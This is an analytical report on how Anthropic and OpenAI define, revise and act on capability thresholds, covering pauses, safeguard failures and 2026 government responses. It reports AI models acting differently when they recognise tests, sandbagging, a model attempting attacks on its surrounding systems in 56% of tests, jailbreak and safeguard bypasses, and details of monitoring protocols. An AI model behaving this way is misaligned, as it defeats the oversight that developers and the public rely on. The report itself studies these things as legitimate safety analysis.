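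Models can clearly still score higher on CoBench. Oddly, though, Mythos 5 did worse on it than Mythos Preview, even though Mythos 5 is the later and stronger model and the choice of problems should have counted against Mythos Preview. Model 2 did much better than Mythos 5 on CoBench but was only about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, a gap Mowshowitz estimates at a month of progress. Someone at the company has to decide which measure to believe. Even an exact number may not settle whether a threshold has been crossed, as METR's estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 showed.

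Slow studies give better evidence, but their results often arrive too late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial in biology and still found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A late result is still useful if it shows that an old model gave novices substantial help, because its successors could probably do the same. A finding that the old model gave little help would not establish that the new one is safely below the threshold.

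Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI calls it "sandbagging" when a model performs differently in a safety or capability test from how it would in real use. Its rule is to test in a way that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

Anthropic's August report described a related experiment, in which researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores even by cheating. The model cheated significantly less on a coding test when they presented the test as a check for cheating, and its reasoning often described not cheating as the desired behaviour. Before this training, presenting the test this way had made no significant difference.

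The experiment concerned a model's behaviour, which matters most for the sabotage threshold. A model that recognises a test of a skill such as hacking can hide what it is able to do, but it can't fake a working exploit. Test recognition therefore casts much more doubt on a claim that a model is safely below the threshold than on a claim that it has crossed it.

Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by adding safeguards as a precaution, but acknowledged that its own uncertainty was a weak reason to ask others to act.

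### Rewriting the thresholds

Anthropic has also changed the wording of its thresholds as its models have approached them. Two of the changes matter most.

| Threshold | Earlier wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons | AI that can "significantly help" threat actors | AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Automated research | AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research (the lower of two levels in 2025) | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubling of progress that is likely to accelerate further |

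Anthropic changed the wording of its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, the month after it assessed Mythos Preview. It said it made the change because the new wording better tracked the danger it was worried about. According to The Next Web, the August report said the company's models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old threshold.

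Mowshowitz thinks a model replacing a scarce specialist is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring every other way a model could help. However, the new wording is more definite, and Anthropic still put strict biology safeguards on Fable 5, so it was not using the change to avoid precautions altogether.

The timing looks more suspicious for automated research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no lower threshold. Dropping the threshold saved Anthropic little work, though. Crossing it would have required the company to explain the main misalignment risks and how it had mitigated them, and the company had already promised sabotage reports on every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The loss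 was mainly to outsiders, who no longer had an earlier threshold to watch for.

Two further revisions clarified the remaining threshold. The February text, "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified the progress of AI, which is considerably harder to double. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It argued that other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution, so there would be no reason to expect the runaway improvement the threshold was meant to detect.

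Both revisions made the threshold harder to meet, but they also resolved real ambiguities. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold anyway. That announcement is the best evidence against the cynical reading, since a company that only wanted to avoid a crossing could have revised the wording again.

Mowshowitz still expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule. But he would set a much higher bar for changes made with a release pending, when a company is most likely to rationalise, and he wants companies to honour a threshold even if they come to think it is mistaken. By comparison, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it used the same definition it had published 17 months earlier.

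At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy and also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The board must approve the changes after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new text and a record of what changed by the day the new text takes effect. Assessing each new model under both the old and new wording for a while would be a stronger protection, because readers could see whether the revision had changed the decision.

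## What a crossing obliges the company to do

When a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it may have to do anything from running more tests to halting development, depending on the threshold. OpenAI's framework still includes a provision for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. Both companies slowed down later that year anyway, though not quite in the way their policies had described.

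### From more testing to a halt

The mildest response is more testing. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to reassess any model that moved up to ASL-3, to confirm that it had not also crossed the next threshold. Stronger responses include adding safeguards against misuse and protecting the model's weights. A company can also limit use by its own staff and AI agents, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. It can restrict the release so that only vetted users get the most dangerous abilities. The most drastic response is to stop developing the model.

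The table shows where OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Anthropic's July 2026 policy call for each.

| Response | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | When the Safety Advisory Group asks for it | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases at the automated-research threshold |
| Misuse safeguards | High in biology or hacking, before outside release | Both weapons thresholds |
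| Protection of the weights | High in any category | Both weapons thresholds; research into much stronger security at the automated-research threshold |
| Limits on internal use | High in hacking, before large-scale internal use; Critical in any category | Logs of all critical development work, which AI checks for threats, at the automated-research threshold |
| Restricted release | One way to meet the misuse standard | Exemptions from the filters for trusted users |
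| Halt to development | Critical in any category, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

OpenAI requires more safeguards when a model reaches High in hacking than when it reaches High in biology. A model that is good at hacking could get around the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, so OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself before using it widely inside the company. The only specific requirement at High in AI self-improvement is better security. OpenAI treats that level mainly as a warning that it should already have made good progress on preparing for Critical.

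OpenAI must halt work "until we have specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That condition alone would let work resume before the safeguards are built, but a separate rule requires any Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Together, the two rules let work resume once adequate safeguards are in place, and OpenAI judges whether they are adequate.

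Companies also promise some responses beyond safeguards on the model. If a model crosses Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, the company will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them. OpenAI promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches its Critical threshold in biology, and to stronger cyberdefence if one reaches its High threshold in hacking.

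### The ASL-3 safeguards in practice

Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the harsher provisions of its policy at the time did not apply. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic would first have had to look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on one subject or switching users to a weaker model. If those had failed, it would have had to withdraw the model or, if it could not protect the weights, delete them. It would also have had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the ASL-3 standard.

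The first of ASL-3's two parts concerns misuse. Anthropic described classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards, and exemptions for some users. It worried most about "universal jailbreaks", techniques that extract detailed answers to most questions in a field. Making a weapon involves many steps, so a trick that works on only one question is much less useful to an attacker. To meet its own standard, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. It also had to find and fix breaches quickly.

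The second part protects the weights against most thieves, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. Anthropic expected this to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. The standard does not cover governments that target the company specifically. On 14 May 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. It argued that the danger in biology came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft.

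Unguarded use did turn out to be the weak point, even without a jailbreak. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. ai.rud.is, also citing the risk report, describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed.

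The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop. Anthropic conceded that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

Anthropic's policy allowed it to give trusted users a less guarded model only if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, provided equivalent assurance. According to The Next Web, the contractors had weak vetting and no logging. Anthropic therefore seems to have unknowingly fallen short of its own standard from the first day.

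After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. The safeguards were off, so the review couldn't test them, but it is fairly good evidence that nobody got far with a weapon, provided Sonnet 5 recognised the dangerous messages.

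A second failure also involved contractors, a few of whom exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

Anthropic has since raised its February estimate of the risk from non-novel weapons from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it did not know about. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic disclosed its mistakes, and said he would have expected some at least as bad. The classifiers were running for the public, and neither failure shows how well they work there. But a safeguard can pass demanding tests and still miss some of the routes by which people reach the model, and outsiders could not have checked for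 this.

### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Instead, it lists for each threshold the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry.

The difference between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends to the industry is clearest at the higher thresholds. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to "SL4", a level defined by the research organisation RAND. GovAI explains that SL4 is meant to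 stop governments from stealing model weights, and that under the old policy this level of security was a future obligation for Anthropic itself.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and added risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of public goals against which it grades its own progress. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the roadmap's plans are fully subject to change, though Anthropic says it will try not to make them less ambitious.

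#### The case for the change

Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. The world could then be less safe than if that company had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

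GovAI gives a second justification. If declaring a crossing triggers a very expensive response, a company has a reason not to declare it, and the public may get a misleading picture of the danger. A smaller obligation makes it easier for the company to be honest about what a model can do. Difficulty was also a factor. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, emphasised how much effort ASL-3 had taken and said that RAND's highest security level was not currently achievable.

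The old promise also had exceptions from the start. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did so, it had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

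OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, its equivalent of this footnote, is stricter in one respect because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which Anthropic's footnote did not. The clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, though OpenAI might find it hard to "rigorously confirm" this. Even without using the clause, OpenAI considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

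Version 3 turned Anthropic's default around. Previously the company would start with strong safeguards and could weaken them because of a rival. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
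| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. That may well be the most likely situation, and Anthropic thinks it is where pausing alone would do the least good. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

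#### The critics' answer

GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had made the pause look more binding than it was and had not corrected that impression. A more general objection is that a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business, so a company that withdraws the promise as that point approaches was never really committed. The same objection applies to Anthropic's new promises, which it can also rewrite.

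GovAI replies that being honest about constraints is better than making a promise nobody will keep. If Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and then used its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, and on reflection it viewed the update more favourably than it had at first.

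This is a good defence of the new policy, but making it means conceding much of what the critics say about the old one. GovAI itself worries that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It also points out that a company that believes only collective action will work should be pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

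The collective-action argument is strongest against long pauses. A company might well become irrelevant if it stopped for two years, but that is much less clear if it stopped for a few weeks. Six months later, OpenAI provided some evidence on short pauses.

### OpenAI's measures for Astra

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because of the Hugging Face incident and its evidence that Astra might be Critical for hacking. Much of what it paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. The table lists the events in order.

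| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
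| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns for the first time, and that its framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

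On 7 August, OpenAI announced a pause only for Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI reported that by 18 August some Astra training and testing met those requirements, while "a significant number" of other workloads were still waiting. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause narrower than the word "pause" implies.

#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

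On a literal reading, OpenAI probably had no duty to halt before it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. It drew that conclusion on 1 September, by which time it believed its safeguards were sufficient to end the duty. Oddly, the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, had already restarted four days before the duty would have begun.

But a model can cross a threshold before the company announces it. If Astra already had the Critical ability in early August, OpenAI should have stopped further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some development continue, and could answer that it had specified adequate safeguards for that work by making it meet the new requirements. That is a reasonable way to treat a model whose status is uncertain, but it is closer to "continue only under stricter conditions" than to "halt".

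In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra might already have reached Critical, OpenAI was still only planning the update, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite of the company's safety rules. Outsiders therefore had no general standard for Critical models to compare with the measures OpenAI chose for Astra.

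The threshold does not fully explain the pause. In its September account, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and the need to secure its training systems, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The threshold's influence is clearer in the measures that applied particularly to Astra, such as the security requirements of 7 August and a rule that OpenAI would monitor the model whenever it used tools.

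#### What changed inside the company

OpenAI more strictly isolated the code its models wrote and cut off riskier work from the internet. It arranged its systems so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach other networks.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which a model used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

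A model attacking another computer could do a lot in an hour, so the isolation has to hold in the meantime. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

#### What changed for users

When it released Astra, OpenAI relied on better refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so the other safeguards matter. OpenAI made Astra more cautious with accounts it considered risky and added monitors that can stop the model from taking unauthorised actions.

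The company initially gave access to advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users could expect some false alarms, including in long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI also built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra attempted none. This suggests that the slowdown coincided with real progress on the model's behaviour, although OpenAI credited the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which must have started well before August.

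The release came 27 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out Critical. During that time the company accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and its announcements about Astra did not invoke the marginal-risk clause. It still released a model that was a major advance in hacking. This shows that a leading company can slow down for some weeks and still compete, though one case can't refute Anthropic's argument about a company pausing alone.

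### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic then slowed down too, although it had given up its promise to do so. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model. He said that no incident had prompted it.

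Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

Anthropic's policy did not require these steps, which came less than three weeks after the company said it had met its automated-research threshold. At that threshold, Anthropic plans security research, comprehensive logs, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and published risk reports. Its only promises to delay depend on competitors, and they probably did not apply. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. When he announced the delay, he presented it as a choice to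 hold the company to a higher standard.

The old policy might have required more than version 3, which let Anthropic choose six weeks. The 2025 version required at least "ASL-4" security, the level meant to stop governments from stealing the weights, if AI progress accelerated dramatically. If Anthropic did not have that security in November, it would have had to pause until it did or invoke its escape clause.

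Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up by delaying. One asked whether it might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders don't know the original schedule, so they can't say how much of the six weeks was a sacrifice.

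#### How much time the delay buys

Even a genuine six-week delay in pretraining may barely affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones these capabilities by two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic held back one training run but continued its research, so it can keep improving its methods.

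The 14-day wait could matter more, though it sounds smaller, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI comes to automate research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's.

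Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race as close as this one. That can be true even if the forecast is right, because a company can lose its position through a delay that barely changes when the technology arrives. The forecast also doesn't measure what Anthropic said the time was for. Six weeks of security work could make the next model considerably harder to steal, even if it arrives almost on schedule.

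Lifland would go much further. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes that safe development is possible. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a kind of if-then commitment, but its condition is a belief held by the company's leadership, which outsiders cannot test.

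## What followed outside the companies

The strongest outside reaction to a dangerous capability came in April 2026, when finance officials in several countries called in banks to discuss the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so the officials can't have been reacting to a crossed threshold. OpenAI formally announced its designation of Astra, and Anthropic its determination on automated research, but neither announcement seems to have led to binding action. Formal designations therefore generally seem to draw little engagement, though a dangerous capability can draw a strong response without one.

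### Five kinds of response

"Engagement" is vague, so the table breaks it into five things that an outsider could observe.

| Kind of response | What counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Reports about the model's ability or the designation | Companies often hand reporters the story |
| Public opinion | A change in what people know or think, measured by a survey | Attitudes to AI change for many other reasons |
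| Official statements | Letters, speeches, meetings and hearings | They cost little, and private ones are easy to miss |
| New rules or money | Laws, orders or budgets | Work on them may have begun earlier |
| Action by other firms | Steps by companies other than the developer | The developer may have organised them |

Each delay starts on the day the company made its claim public. A response is binding if it legally requires someone to do something. Letters that only urge people to act are not binding.

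The cause of a response is harder to identify because crossings tend to coincide with something else that attracts attention, such as an incident, a product launch, a resignation or a share sale. The best clues are what people said they were responding to and whether they had started before the crossing. News coverage is also hard to interpret without counts of articles before and after each crossing, because individual reports show that a story reached a national audience but not how much attention it got.

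### The biological designations of 2025

The national press covered at least some of the biological designations from May to July 2025, since Fortune reported OpenAI's warning in June. By December, Axios gave that warning and the July designation one sentence of background in a story about hacking.

Other companies also added safeguards in 2025. OpenAI's designation came about two months after Anthropic's, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was a response, because OpenAI's own test results and framework would have called for safeguards whatever Anthropic did.

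It is unclear whether any legislature or regulator acted because of these designations. Officials may have responded privately or in ways that drew little coverage, so the scarcity of reports is weak evidence that they did nothing. The designations also coincided with the launches of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, so it is hard to separate interest in the danger from interest in the products.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

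Members of Congress were worried about AI and hacking before Mythos Preview. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) reported on a hearing on 17 December 2025, a week after OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Axios, members of both parties recognised the danger but did not know what to do about it. Axios called the hearing "highly anticipated", so Congress had presumably scheduled it before OpenAI's warning.

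The response to Mythos Preview was much faster and broader. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve meet the heads of large banks |
| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada meets the country's major banks |
| 15 April | 8 | British ministers write to business leaders |
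| 28 April | 21 | Axios reports a briefing for congressional staff |
| 15 May | 38 | British financial authorities issue a joint statement |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump signs an executive order on AI and cybersecurity |
| 12 June | 66 | US Commerce Department restricts access to two later Anthropic models |

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes the first meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of banks including Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs at short notice. Regulators consider all the banks summoned important to the stability of the financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the two officials were worried about the financial system, and that the meeting was unrelated to the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

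The same-day response was probably less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with US officials before the announcement and many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Even so, the officials clearly took the warning seriously. None of Anthropic's published examples was about a financial institution, though one involved a browser flaw that could let a malicious website read data from another site, such as a victim's bank.

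Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had already chosen a limited release, so it is hard to tell whether the government changed the company's plans.

Officials elsewhere held similar meetings. India's finance minister met banks on 23 April, and participants in a meeting hosted by Japan's Financial Services Agency the next day agreed to set up a working group. At the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system (CMS, *AI and Cyber Risk*, 2026).

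#### Britain's letters and guidance

British officials mostly responded by telling companies to improve their defences. In an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. In a speech the following week, Jarvis said that AISI had tested Mythos and that Kendall was meeting major firms (UK government, 2026).

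The communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black), cites AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, which makes the connection to the model unusually clear. Ofcom also said it would contact the operators again to review their progress, which gave them some reason to act on the letter.

On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly warned that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the statement created no new regulatory requirements but indicated how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing ones. A firm that ignored the warning might therefore find it harder to justify its security measures to the regulator later.

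#### The American executive order

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies had briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The briefing was one of the first that lawmakers had received from the companies about the threat from their new cyber models. On 13 May a bipartisan group of 32 House members wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director about revisiting federal cybersecurity policy.

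The executive order of 2 June went further, but not as far as some officials wanted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former White House AI "czar", helped keep the final version's testing framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory.

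The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mainly binds the government itself. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. AI companies can choose whether to show the government their models before release. The order provided no new money for defence, but directed budget officials to check whether existing grants could support work on AI that finds vulnerabilities.

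The order does not name Mythos Preview, but outsiders credited the model with influencing it. Axios called the order an attempt to strengthen defences as models like Mythos exposed vulnerabilities. A&O Shearman, another law firm, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI. The timing fits this account, but 56 days is a short time to draft, cancel and renegotiate an order, so some of the work may have begun before the announcement.

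#### What the officials were reacting to

The officials were reacting to a hacking ability and to a company that considered it too dangerous to release widely.

Anthropic's April assessment found that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but this finding drew little visible reaction. The strong reaction described above, including the letters, meetings and orders, all concerned hacking, which had no threshold. The comparison is limited because Anthropic's announcement emphasised hacking. If the company had withheld the model because of biology, health ministries might have called the emergency meetings.

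Other firms also acted, mostly at Anthropic's invitation. Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and others joined Project Glasswing and used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. Within two weeks, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. That work may have improved security more than most of the official letters did, and it didn't depend on a threshold either.

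### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department took the only binding action against an AI company in these four cases. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

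Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at such short notice, so it turned off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. It had released both models three days earlier. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block users' access to the underlying model's hacking abilities.

Officials told Anthropic that they had issued the order after learning of a way around those safeguards, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Mayer Brown, citing public reports, says the warning came from another US company. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would also draw out similar abilities from models the government had not restricted, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

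If Anthropic was right about that, the government was not applying a capability threshold, since a threshold would have covered every model with the ability. The capability still mattered, though, because the Commerce Department would have had little reason to worry about a way around the safeguards of a model that couldn't hack.

Politics may also have played a part. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security.

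Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon until a government believed it. If he was right, the company's warnings did lead the government to act, but not in the way the company wanted. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they use a transparent and fair process set out in law. Ball suggested some people worried about extinction from AI, perhaps including Anthropic employees, might still welcome the order because it could slow development.

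The Commerce Department began easing the order on 26 June, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had previously advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Also on 26 June, another developer, which was not under the order, said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

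### Astra and the open letter

Astra should be a better test than Mythos Preview of how society responds, because OpenAI formally announced that the model had crossed its highest hacking threshold. But the announcement came soon after the Hugging Face incident, which weakens the test. Several events that look like responses to Astra were responses to something else or began too early to be responses to it.

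| Date in 2026 | Event | Could Astra's crossing have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | No, OpenAI had not yet said anything about Astra |
| End of July | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies call for ways to slow automated AI development | No, for the same reason |
| 27 August | More than 100 organisations sign an open letter on cyber defence | The 7 August notice might have contributed, but the designation came later |
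| Early September | Two members of Congress propose suspending AI development, and an Anthropic researcher resigns | Possibly, but the resignation had other stated reasons |
| 1 December | AISI reports that its tests support the Critical rating | Partly, since AISI was testing the models OpenAI had rated |

No legislator seems to have responded specifically to the designation of 1 September, although a statement or letter could easily have escaped national attention. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office covers OpenAI's August notice about Astra and the AI Kill Switch Act together, which could make the bill look like a response to the notice, but the article links the bill to the Hugging Face incident.

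#### What the signatories promised

The open letter is probably the most impressive action by other firms. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 signatories, and TechInformed later reported more than 150 besides OpenAI. The signatories included major banks and Hugging Face itself.

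The letter's text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, has requests for four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence as an immediate priority for its leaders and fix its most dangerous weaknesses first.
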